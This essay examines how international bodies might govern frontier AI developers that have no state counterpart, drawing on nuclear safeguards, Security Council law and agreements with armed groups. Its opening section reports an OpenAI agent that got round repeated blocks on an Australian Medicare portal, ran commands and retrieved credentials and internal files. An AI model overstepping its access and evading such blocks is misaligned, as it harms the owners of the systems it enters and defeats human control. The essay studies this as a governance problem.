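# International institutions for governing frontier AI developers without state counterparts

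## What a state counterpart does in international governance

Governments set up international institutions to deal with cross-border matters such as nuclear material and mail. These institutions work almost entirely through governments, which sign the agreements, apply them at home and take the blame when something goes wrong. A few private companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and when one of them causes trouble abroad, there may be no government that has promised anything on its behalf, a situation Australia faced in 2026.

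On 18 June of that year (already the 19th in Australia), the American company OpenAI was running an unreleased model on practice research tasks, including one about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was an agent that could browse, write code and act online without a person approving each step. A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked the model, which found a way round the blocks. According to OpenAI's account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no sign that the model reached patient records.

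OpenAI's security staff had logged the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. They emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, uses to collect security tips from the public. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament, the agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, which the company's public statement later that month contradicted.

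Australian officials then dealt with OpenAI directly. The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, contacted the company's Australian team and helped to arrange a call with its security staff in San Francisco. Anthony Albanese complained in person to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the mailbox, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). When a committee member asked why nobody had gone straight to a minister, Kwon replied that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", KBC's *OpenAI admits response to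 Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

Governments are the counterparties in a nuclear accident. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, a few months after Chernobyl. It requires a government to promptly notify the states at risk when radiation from its territory may cross a border, regardless of who owns the plant. Each party must name a contact point that is available at all hours. No comparable treaty covers AI accidents, so OpenAI could choose when to send the notice, what to write in it and whom to send it to.

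### The five jobs

Scholars use "institution" broadly, for shared rules and habits as well as for organisations. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states on general principles that specify proper conduct for a class of actions. Here, "institution" means only an organisation with staff, a budget and a mandate. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that an international body holds under a treaty, a UN Security Council resolution or a contract. It defines what officials may do, but they have normally relied on a state counterpart to let them do it. The state counterpart is the government that signs the agreement, carries it out at home and answers for breaches. Its work consists of five separate jobs, which are easy to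 mistake for one because they usually come together.

Apart from measures that the Security Council can impose, an international obligation binds a state because the state accepted it. An international operation on a state's territory also needs host-state consent, the government's agreement to its presence and tasks. A company can accept obligations too, by contract or public pledge, but OpenAI had accepted none towards Australia specifying when it must report a breach. Kwon said the firm had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary actions. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that the decision to notify was at their discretion. As a result, on 18 September an aide to the responsible minister was trying to work out from news coverage whether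 OpenAI's self-imposed disclosure periods, six business days for some incidents and twelve for others, applied to the Medicare breach. The security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent.

A government also makes the rule binding at home. Most treaties do not bind private firms until a domestic law, licence or regulation repeats the obligation and attaches a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids to the state, and to pass penal laws to that effect. Australia has begun to legislate without a treaty. In November its government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including compulsory incident reporting by AI companies, and announced a regulator able to impose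 significant penalties. It plans to bring the bill to parliament in 2027. The law may well settle a developer's obligations to Australia after an accident, but it would not give Australian officials access to a laboratory in San Francisco.

The state's third job is to get inspectors into laboratories, and here a company's cooperation is less of a substitute for the state than in the other jobs. An inspector from an international body needs a visa, a right to enter private premises, and protection from arrest and lawsuits over her official work. Her instruments have to clear customs and her samples have to leave the country. A company can let her in and hand over its logs, but it cannot issue the visa or grant immunity from its country's courts. In the portal case, no international inspector had any right to look at OpenAI's records. Services Australia went through its own logs to check that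 the model had done no more than the notification described, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

A state counterpart also answers for breaches. International law does not automatically treat a private company's conduct as an act of its state, but the state is responsible for keeping its own promises. If it has promised that certain material will stay in civilian use and a firm on its territory diverts some, the state owes an explanation and cannot excuse itself by blaming the firm. With no such promise in place, Australia's complaint went to Altman and the apology came from Kwon. Accounts differ on why Altman did not appear, but in both, OpenAI decided who would answer and to which committee.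 The Straits Times says he declined to attend the Sydney hearing. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, says that the committee holding that hearing had never asked for him, and that the invitation he did not take up came at short notice from a separate Senate inquiry.

Last, a government can make commitments for everyone under its authority, including firms that do not exist yet. Kwon promised that OpenAI would from now on notify those affected at once, even with partial information, but that promise commits only OpenAI. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach of Australian government sites, and that it would have reported one within days. Executives from Microsoft and Google also attended. Developers not represented there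 had promised nothing. The recipients of such notices are fragmented too, since OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents with its agents.

### An ordinary nuclear inspection

All five jobs are easy to see in nuclear safeguards, where they are routine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It does this under safeguards agreements, which most states have concluded because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires them to. The Canadian government signed Canada's agreement, which dates from 1972. Bruce Power, a private company that runs a large nuclear power station on Lake Huron, could not have signed it.

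Canadian law ties Bruce Power to the agreement. The national regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, licenses the station, and its regulations require every licence holder to take all necessary measures to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreement. An operator that refused would risk its licence. The company counts its nuclear material and reports to the commission, which sends the national accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna.

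Before an inspection, the IAEA proposes inspectors by name, and the Canadian government may object to any of them. The agency also gives the government notice of the visit. Its 1972 model agreement sets the notice period at a week for most routine inspections and 24 hours for plants that process plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, though later arrangements allow shorter notice. A Canadian official may accompany the inspectors, provided this does not delay them. At the gate, the company's staff check passes, hand out radiation badges and lead the visitors to the spent fuel pools. There the inspectors compare the records with the fuel in the pools, examine the seals and service the agency's cameras. Canada grants the inspectors immunity for their official acts.

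The IAEA also sends its findings to the Canadian government and asks it to explain any discrepancies in the figures. If the IAEA's Board of Governors concludes that it cannot verify that all the material is still in peaceful use, the board can demand action from the state and report the matter to the Security Council. A plant manager can make an inspection easier or harder, but his legal relations are almost entirely with his own regulator rather than the IAEA.

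A government keeps this role even when it says it did not know about the activity in question. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a national research institute had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium in 2000 without the government's knowledge. The agency inspected the sites and put its questions to the South Korean government rather than proceeding against the scientists. Its board expressed serious concern that the state had failed to report the work.

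### Two different gaps

If a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day, took Bruce Power's place and there were no Canada, the developer could still let inspectors in. But the arrangement would lack two things that people tend to conflate when they argue about AI companies "not being states", although a party can have either without the other. The first is sovereign authority, which is the power to make law, admit or expel foreigners, grant immunity and join treaties. The second is a single representative whose signature commits everyone concerned.

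| | One representative | Several, with no common representative |
|---|---|---|
| **Sovereign authority** | A recognised government: Canada in its dealings with the IAEA | Two rival governments of one state: Libya after 2014, with one in the east and one in Tripoli |
| **No sovereign authority** | One company or one secessionist movement: the Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia, 2005 | Many factions or many developers: Somalia's armed factions in 1992; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others today |

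Libya in those years was still a state with treaties in force, but an international official who needed a Libyan signature had to decide whose would count. The Free Aceh Movement had the reverse problem. Its leaders could sign for their fighters, and did in the 2005 peace agreement with Indonesia, but the movement had no legal power to admit the foreign monitors who supervised the peace. The monitors came at the Indonesian government's invitation.

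Each gap has to be filled separately. Developers could quickly appoint a joint negotiator to represent those that joined, but the negotiator could not give an inspector immunity or bind a start-up that stayed out. If mergers left only one frontier developer in the world, an international body would have a single company to deal with, but that company would still have no power to legislate.

Judged by their own attributes, frontier developers belong in the bottom right-hand cell with the Somali factions. But each has a home state, where it is legally incorporated and does most of its work, and that state could do all five jobs for its developers just as Canada does them for Bruce Power. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states retain formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, while a small number of companies decide what to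 build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. Natorski finds that in the international frameworks that existed up to mid-2025, states remain the decisive decision-makers however many other participants there are. The two accounts are compatible because governments write the agreements, but these are overwhelmingly non-binding and so have left the decisions Chesterman lists with the companies.

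A home state with this capacity may decline to use it internationally. According to The Indian Express, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. A day later, Altman told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Not all home states refuse, and China's ambassador called for cross-border cooperation at the same meeting. Willing governments elsewhere cannot take the home state's place. Australia and more than 20 other countries backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models that month, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), but Australia cannot consent on behalf of a company in California.

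A frontier developer lacks a state counterpart for a particular international commitment when no government with authority over the developer has accepted the commitment, made it binding at home and agreed to answer for its breach. The lack can be partial. For example, a home state might agree to report AI incidents to other governments but refuse to admit inspectors, and its developers would then have a counterpart for incident reporting but not for inspections. The lack can also end quickly if an administration changes its mind, which could not happen in Somalia in 1992 because there was no administration.

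## Whether international law can bind a company or an armed group

In Jerusalem in September 1948, gunmen from Lehi, a Zionist armed group, killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, and a French colonel who was with him. The UN wanted compensation, but it was unclear whether an organisation could bring a claim under international law as states do, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice. Although an armed group had carried out the killings, the Assembly asked only about claims against a responsible government, which the judges took to mean a state.

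The International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* is still the main authority on where an international body's powers come from. The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, does not expressly give the organisation international legal personality, which is the capacity to hold its own rights and duties under international law. The judges inferred it because the UN could not otherwise perform the tasks that governments had given it. They added that this does not make the UN a state, still less "a super-State" (full text in Open Casebook's *International organizations*). A state has every right and duty that international law recognises, while an organisation has only those that follow from its purposes and functions.

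The Charter also contains no power to claim damages on behalf of an injured employee. The judges held, by eleven votes to four, that the Charter implied one. They reasoned that the UN sends people on dangerous missions, and that its agents can be independent only if they don't have to rely on their own governments for protection. They concluded that an organisation must have the powers essential to its duties, even if its founders did not write them down. Judge Green Hackworth, one of the four dissenters, would have implied only the powers necessary to exercise those expressly granted. The judges also held that the UN could claim against states outside it, as Israel then was, because fifty states representing the vast majority of the international community could create a legal person that non-members had to accept too. Israel paid the UN about $54,600 in 1950.

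An international organisation's implied powers have limits. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to advise the World Health Organization on whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the organisation's functions covered the health effects of such weapons but not their legality. An agency founded to test AI models could probably sign contracts with developers and send staff to their laboratories without an express clause in its treaty. But the doctrine of implied powers only widens what the agency itself may do, so it places no duty on a company that has not agreed to one.

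### Treaties and those who did not sign them

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. The countries that backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models could found an AI agency, but its treaty would not bind the United States or American companies.

Yet states can write treaties that place duties directly on private parties. Article 3 of each of the four 1949 Geneva Conventions sets minimum standards of humane treatment for "each Party" to a civil war. Only the government has ratified the conventions, but lawyers broadly agree that Article 3 also binds the rebels. They disagree about why. On one common explanation, a government that ratifies a treaty accepts it for everyone under its authority. Rebels can object that they are fighting that authority.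 A company cannot make the same objection, because it exists legally only through the law of its home state.

International criminal law also applies to private individuals. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it could try a chief executive but not her company. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, however, convicted a newspaper company, Akhbar Beirut, of contempt in 2016 for publishing details of alleged confidential witnesses, and fined it 6,000 euros. A company can thus owe duties to an international body and be fined for breaking them, but governments seldom create such duties. Even this tribunal's founding agreement was never ratified by Lebanon's parliament, and the UN Security Council brought it into force in 2007.

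### Whom the Security Council can bind

UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII, once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can impose measures without the consent of those affected. Article 25 mentions only members, and on a strict reading a resolution can bind an armed group or a company only through a government. Those who think the Council can directly bind non-state actors point out that it has made demands of named factions for decades, including the rebel movement UNITA in Angola in 1993. They also argue that members gave the Council responsibility for peace on behalf of everyone under their authority, and that the Council would be of little use in a civil war if it could address only governments.

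The International Court of Justice (2010) came close to settling this question in its advisory opinion on Kosovo. In 1999 the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1244 under Chapter VII, which placed Kosovo under temporary UN administration. Kosovo's leaders declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, and the General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was lawful. The answer depended partly on whether Resolution 1244 had prohibited the signatories, who were not a state, from declaring independence.

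The judges held that a court must decide case by case, from all the relevant circumstances, whom the Council intended to bind. The resolution's wording is an important indicator. A court should also look at the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions the Council invoked. It may also need to consider members' statements at the time, other resolutions on the same issue and later practice.

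Under this test, Resolution 1244 did not bind the signatories of Kosovo's declaration of independence. Most of its paragraphs address member states and UN officials. Only two address anyone else. One demands that the Kosovo Liberation Army and other armed groups stop their attacks and demilitarise, and the other demands that "all concerned" cooperate with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Earlier resolutions had named the Kosovo Albanian leadership, and one made four demands of it, so the Council could have addressed those leaders in Resolution 1244 if it had wanted to. Resolution 1244 also set no conditions for Kosovo's final status, whereas 19 days later the Council spelled out what a settlement in Cyprus must contain. Ten of the fourteen judges concluded that the declaration had broken no rule of international law.

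So the court never held a non-state actor to an obligation imposed by the Council, and advisory opinions are not binding. But the court's test would make little sense if only states could have such obligations. The judges also found no sign that the Council had meant to impose anything on other actors "beyond" the two demands, which implies that the demands themselves were obligations.

Whether a Security Council resolution bound AI developers would depend largely on its drafting. A resolution that called on the industry to behave responsibly would bind no company. If the Council cited Chapter VII and decided that certain named developers must admit inspectors, the duty would probably be binding under the court's test. The drafters would also have to consider successors and affiliates. The judges found that the signatories of Kosovo's declaration of independence had acted as representatives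 of their people rather than as the Assembly of Kosovo, so the rules limiting the assembly's powers did not apply to them. A developer might similarly try to avoid a resolution by moving its models to a new subsidiary.

### Sanctions lists and orders to legislate

A company may refuse to obey even a resolution that clearly binds it, and the Security Council has no police or courts of its own to force it to comply. In practice, the Council has mostly worked through governments, telling them whom to punish or what to prohibit.

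The UN Security Council's best-known sanctions list began with Resolution 1267 in October 1999. The Taliban then controlled most of Afghanistan, but only three states recognised them as its government. The Council demanded that they hand over Osama bin Laden, and it ordered all states to freeze their funds and ground their aircraft. A later resolution extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates, and a committee of Council members began to list people, companies and charities by name. The committee chooses the targets, but banks block accounts under the law of their own countries. If the Council listed an AI developer, the company could lose its banks and customers in every country that complied. This would punish the developer severely for defying the Council, but it would not give anyone access to its laboratories.

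People on the lists soon challenged them as unfair. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing, and the European Community froze his funds. He went to court, as did Al Barakaat, a listed money-transfer foundation in Sweden. A lower European court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that the Security Council required. In 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It left the Council's resolutions in place but annulled the European regulation as it applied to the two, because they had had no chance to answer the case against them. The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on its list, and he won again in court in 2010.

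The Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009, under pressure from Kadi's case and others. The Ombudsperson is an independent official who gathers information from governments, speaks to the person on the list and reports to the committee. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member takes the matter to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case. The post covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so a developer on a new list would have no such review unless the Council provided for one. Without that review, European courts might well refuse to uphold the freeze.

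Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to prohibit all non-state actors, not just named ones, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also enforce the ban, account for and guard sensitive materials, and check what crosses their borders. The resolution followed the exposure of a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had sold uranium-enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea with help from private suppliers, including a Malaysian factory. Existing treaties mainly restrained states, so the Council used Chapter VII to require governments to control private actors as well. A committee collects governments' reports on their laws but cannot punish a government that does little, and implementation has been uneven.

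Some governments objected that fifteen states were making general laws for 191, and that parliaments had no chance to reject them through ratification. Supporters replied that a treaty would take years and leave gaps, and all fifteen Council members voted in favour. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to license large training runs and make developers report accidents. The duty would fall on governments, so nobody would have to settle whether the Council can bind a company. Foreign inspectors would gain access only if the Council explicitly provided for it.

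### What human rights law asks of companies

Human rights treaties also place their obligations on states. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such rights, "each State Party" undertakes to respect the rights of people under its authority and to ensure that they enjoy them. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) trace this design to a view of the state as the main source of oppression, and argue that it is increasingly ill-suited to a world where large companies develop so much of AI. But they accept that human rights law does not currently oblige private developers to take precautions.

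In 2003, a UN expert body proposed draft norms that would have given companies human rights duties of their own. The following year, governments on the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. John Ruggie, a scholar of multilateralism, then worked on an alternative for six years, and in 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed his Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

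The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights leave the legal duty to protect people with the state and give companies a "responsibility to respect" human rights. A company should publish a commitment and look for harm that its business may cause or contribute to. It should act on what it finds, check whether the response works, report on it, and help to put right any harm it has caused. The responsibility applies whether or not the home government meets its own duty, so it covers developers whose home state is reluctant to act. But nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the principles until a legislature turns them into law, as France did in part in 2017 for its largest firms.

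The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, makes a similar distinction in its wording. As Chesterman points out, states commit in it to ensure by 2030 that their legislation on digital technologies complies with international law, including human rights law. They only "call on" technology companies and developers to respect human rights. Even the states' commitment adds little legal force because the compact is not a treaty, though the human rights obligations it refers to already bind states.

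### Whether states must already regulate AI risk

If developers have no duty, their home states may already have a duty to regulate them. Druzin and colleagues argue that every state has such a duty because of the risk that AI causes human extinction. They rely first on the precautionary principle. In its best-known form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They regard this as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment. They also rely on the right to life, which requires states to take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life, including threats that come from private parties or whose victims live abroad. Together, they argue, these rules require states to regulate AI development now, even though experts disagree about how likely the danger is.

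A state can break international law by failing to regulate companies. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures necessary to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction (quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025). According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the court also read the Paris Agreement as requiring governments to use due diligence over private activities. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) explains that the duties apply even to states outside the climate treaties, but the opinion created no direct obligations for business. A University of Auckland commentary notes that the judges paid relatively little attention to private actors overall. The analogy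 with AI is limited because the court could draw on decades of scientific assessment of climate change and on treaties about it.

The claim about precaution is weaker, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite much of the evidence against it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards customary status. The tribunal insisted on precaution in its 2024 climate opinion, but that opinion concerned marine pollution. Trade appeal judges wrote in 1998 that the principle still awaited an authoritative formulation outside environmental law. James Crawford, a leading authority on international law, wrote that it can be read as justifying precautionary regulation, which falls short of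 a duty to regulate. On that reading, a government could use the principle to defend AI restrictions against a trading partner's complaint, but would not violate it by doing nothing.

The right to life may not oblige a state to act against a risk that is still distant. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate" risk to particular people. Druzin and colleagues argue that the court is less strict about immediacy when it considers dangerous activities, such as reservoirs and waste sites near homes. They add that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, does not require a threat to be imminent, and cite its 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas. But the committee found no violation of the islanders'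 right to life, partly because Australia still had 10 to 15 years to protect them. It did uphold their claims about home life and culture. A home state could likewise answer that it still has time to deal with AI.

Even if the argument succeeds, few bodies could apply it to the states that matter most, the United States and China. Druzin and colleagues hope that human rights tribunals will hear such cases. The United States ratified the covenant but does not accept complaints from individuals under it, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. The right to life is also part of customary law, which binds both, but no international court can decide another state's claim against either country without the consent of the country being sued.

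A narrower duty is better established. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. If the US government learned that a Californian company's agents were breaking into Australian government servers and did nothing, Australia could argue that the United States had breached this duty, without having to argue that AI could cause human extinction. Governments still disagree about whether the duty is binding when the harm is done through computer networks.

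### Legal powers and likely votes

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and in 2014 the Security Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one. After a similar finding about AI, the Council could order states to license developers, or it could address orders directly to named companies. It could also set up an inspectorate by resolution, without a treaty, as it did with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Such orders would bind the companies' governments, but it is debatable whether they would bind the companies themselves.

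Adopting them would take nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. The United States and China, the main home states of frontier developers, both have a veto. Resolution 1540 faced no such obstacle, since the US president at the time had asked for it in the General Assembly seven months earlier. Trump, by contrast, used a General Assembly speech to reject global control of AI.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which requested the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Kosovo with only 77 votes in favour, 6 against and 74 abstentions. A majority there could ask the court whether governments must regulate the AI developers under their authority. The answer would not be binding, and it would concern the duties of home states rather than the companies' own.

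## Agreements with armed groups and with those who hold disputed sites

An international body that cannot get an order from the Security Council can still seek a written commitment from whoever is in control. UN agencies have obtained such commitments from armed groups for decades, mostly to deliver food or protect children. In 1993 Somali faction leaders signed promises to disarm, and in 1999 the Kosovo Liberation Army signed one for NATO. These commitments are usually agreements without recognition, meaning written commitments between an international body and a non-state actor that leave the actor's legal status unchanged.

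The model is Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which covers civil wars. Many of the governments that negotiated it feared that rebels would cite their duties under it as proof that they had a status like a state's. The article therefore ends by declaring that its application "shall not affect the legal status of the Parties to the conflict". According to the Red Cross's 1952 commentary, governments would never have adopted the article without this clause. The clause lets a government observe Article 3 and still try captured rebels for treason. The article also urges the two sides to adopt more of the conventions by special agreement and allows an impartial humanitarian body to offer its services to both.

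The clause addresses legal status, but the parties must still agree on who can sign for the group, what the group gets in return, how its conduct will be checked, and what the consequence will be if it breaks the agreement.

### Relief flights to southern Sudan

In 1988 famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in southern Sudan, where rebels had been fighting the government since 1983. Both sides had blocked food. In the spring of 1989 James Grant, the head of UNICEF, persuaded Prime Minister Sadiq al-Mahdi and John Garang, leader of the rebel Sudan People's Liberation Movement and its army (SPLM/A), to let the UN feed civilians on both sides of the front. Garang and the government each made their promises to the UN rather than to each other. The programme, Operation Lifeline Sudan, lasted until the war ended in 2005.

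Operation Lifeline Sudan came close to a tripartite agreement among an international body, a non-state actor and the state with legal authority over that actor. The Sudanese government consented, as host state, to operations in territory it did not control, and it could withdraw that consent. UNICEF ran the southern part of the operation from Kenya, and its planes could land only at airstrips that Khartoum had cleared. In February 1998 the government banned flights to Bahr el Ghazal, a southern region already short of food, and kept most of the ban in place for about two months. Tens of thousands of people died in the famine that year.

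The UN could not rely on the Sudanese government's consent to protect relief workers in towns held by John Garang's Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), and the government would not answer for what his troops did. The UN therefore needed a commitment from Garang himself, which he gave in July 1995 in the Agreement on Ground Rules. Both signatories declared their support for the Geneva Conventions and the Convention on the Rights of the Child. They agreed that aid was only for civilians in need and that armed men must stay out of relief compounds, vehicles and aircraft. The SPLM/A undertook to protect aid workers and their property. In return, the agencies accepted its relief arm, the Sudan Relief and Rehabilitation Association, as their official counterpart in rebel areas.

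The SPLM/A had split in 1991, so the UN needed more than one signature. The *SPLM-United / Operation Lifeline Sudan Agreement on Ground Rules* (1996) was a similar bargain with Lam Akol, who led one of the breakaway factions. Pierce Gerety, UNICEF's chief of operations and the coordinator of the relief programme, signed for the UN. Because he was a relief manager rather than the Secretary-General or a diplomat, the UN could more easily present the document as a working arrangement with no bearing on Akol's political claims.

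The operation's staff taught the rules to commanders and local officials, and took complaints to the movement's leaders. Garang's officers knew that the staff's only serious penalty was to stop the flights, which would have hurt hungry civilians before any soldier. In 1998 a joint inquiry by the operation and the rebels' relief arm found that soldiers and chiefs were taking a share of the food after it reached the people it was meant for.

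According to CSRF, a research service for aid agencies in South Sudan, an independent analysis found that the Ground Rules had influenced five areas: programme coordination, the programme's security system, aid management, protection work, and capacity-building and good governance. Most of these concern how agencies and local officials worked together. Improving that was a real achievement in a war zone, but much less than changing how the SPLM/A fought.

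The UN also could not stop the rebels from rewriting the terms. In 2000 the SPLM/A told private relief groups to sign a new agreement by 1 March or leave its territory. According to *Sudan Rebel Aid* (Stearns 2000), the agreement restricted their work and introduced a series of new taxes, and some leading groups left rather than sign. By then, relations among the three main parties, the government, the SPLM and the UN, had become more formal. All three sat on a Technical Committee on Humanitarian Assistance, which produced a security protocol and standards for rail and road corridors across the front in 1998, and an agreement on the protection of civilians in 1999 (United Nations 2000).

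### Action plans on child soldiers

The UN could offer food in Sudan, but its work on child soldiers depends mainly on reputation. Since 2001 the Security Council has asked the Secretary-General to name the armies and armed groups that recruit children, and it later added those that kill, maim, rape or abduct them or attack schools and hospitals. UN staff in each country verify the cases, and the Secretary-General lists the names in an annex to an annual report. The latest, the United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2026), came out in June. According to The Star's *UN reports record violations of children in conflict* (2026), the UN report lists 67 armed groups and the government forces of eight countries.

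A listed party can get off the list by signing an action plan with the UN and carrying it out. A typical plan requires commanders to issue an order against recruiting children, release those already in the ranks, check the ages of new recruits and let UN staff inspect camps and bases. The UN helps return the children to civilian life. Once UN staff have verified that the party has completed every step, it becomes eligible for removal. The UN's public guidance states that talks on a plan do not amount to recognition, and the annual report adds that discussing a non-state party does not prejudge its legal status.

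Nepal's Maoists went through the whole procedure. They made peace with the government in 2006 and moved their fighters into camps, where UN staff interviewed them and identified nearly 3,000 who had been under 18 when the truce began. Most of these young people were still in the camps in December 2009, when the Maoists, the government and the UN signed an action plan for their release. They left early in 2010, and UN monitors checked that the party did not recruit them again. The UN removed the Maoists from the list in 2011.

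The United Nations counts 38 action plans since the programme began, 27 of them with armed groups. It has removed twelve parties for full compliance. Nine of these were armed groups, five in Côte d'Ivoire and one each in Nepal, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. By the time it was removed, each of the nine had entered a peace process or was fighting on the government's side. Such a group has less need of child soldiers and more to gain from a good reputation, so it might well have released the children without a plan.

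Fifteen of the armed groups on the June 2026 list already have an action plan or a similar commitment. Two of them, both in the Central African Republic, signed in 2019. In 2025 UN staff still attributed 37 cases of child recruitment to one and 106 to a coalition that includes the other, although both also released children that year. The Houthis in Yemen signed in 2022. They still recruit children and restrict the monitors' movements, and they are holding UN employees in detention. The only two armed groups that came off the list in 2026 no longer existed.

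Watchlist (2026), an alliance of aid and human rights groups, reports that the UN Secretary-General's special representative for children and armed conflict told a workshop in 2026 that her office's work had contributed to the release of more than 220,000 children over thirty years. That total includes children released by government armies as well as armed groups, and children released without an action plan. It does not show how many would have stayed in the ranks without a signed agreement.

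A group that breaks its plan stays on the list and is named again in the next report. Listing triggers no automatic penalty, though the Security Council has imposed sanctions on some commanders for recruiting children, notably in Congo. An international body could publish a similar list of AI developers that fail to report accidents, but it would first need to verify cases. The UN does this through staff on the ground who can talk to children and their families. With AI accidents, the information may come from the developer itself, as in the Medicare case, where Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI.

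Governments control much of this process too. When the Council set up the monitoring system in 2005, it required the UN's dialogue with armed groups to take place within a framework of cooperation with the government concerned. In Myanmar, two ethnic armed groups, the Karen National Liberation Army and the Karenni Army, said nearly twenty years ago that they wanted to make commitments on child soldiers, but the government would not let UN officials conclude plans with them. Both groups are still on the list and have no plan.

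Geneva Call, a private Swiss organisation founded in 2000, does not need the same permission. It invites armed groups to sign Deeds of Commitment, first on landmines and later on the protection of children, sexual violence, health care and hunger. A group's leaders sign along with Geneva Call, and the Canton of Geneva keeps the document. The deeds repeat the clause in Article 3 on legal status. Signatories report on their own compliance and accept visits, and Geneva Call can publicise a breach. About fifty groups have signed the deed on landmines. A private body can act faster and with fewer diplomatic complications because its signature commits no government. But a group gains less from signing with Geneva Call, which cannot take anyone off a UN list.

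### Chemical weapons inspectors behind rebel lines

A technical inspection tests an informal bargain more than a relief flight does, because inspectors look for evidence of wrongdoing. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack near Aleppo. The Secretary-General sent a mission with experts from the World Health Organization and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that polices the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its task was "to ascertain the facts" (United Nations, 2013). The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs.

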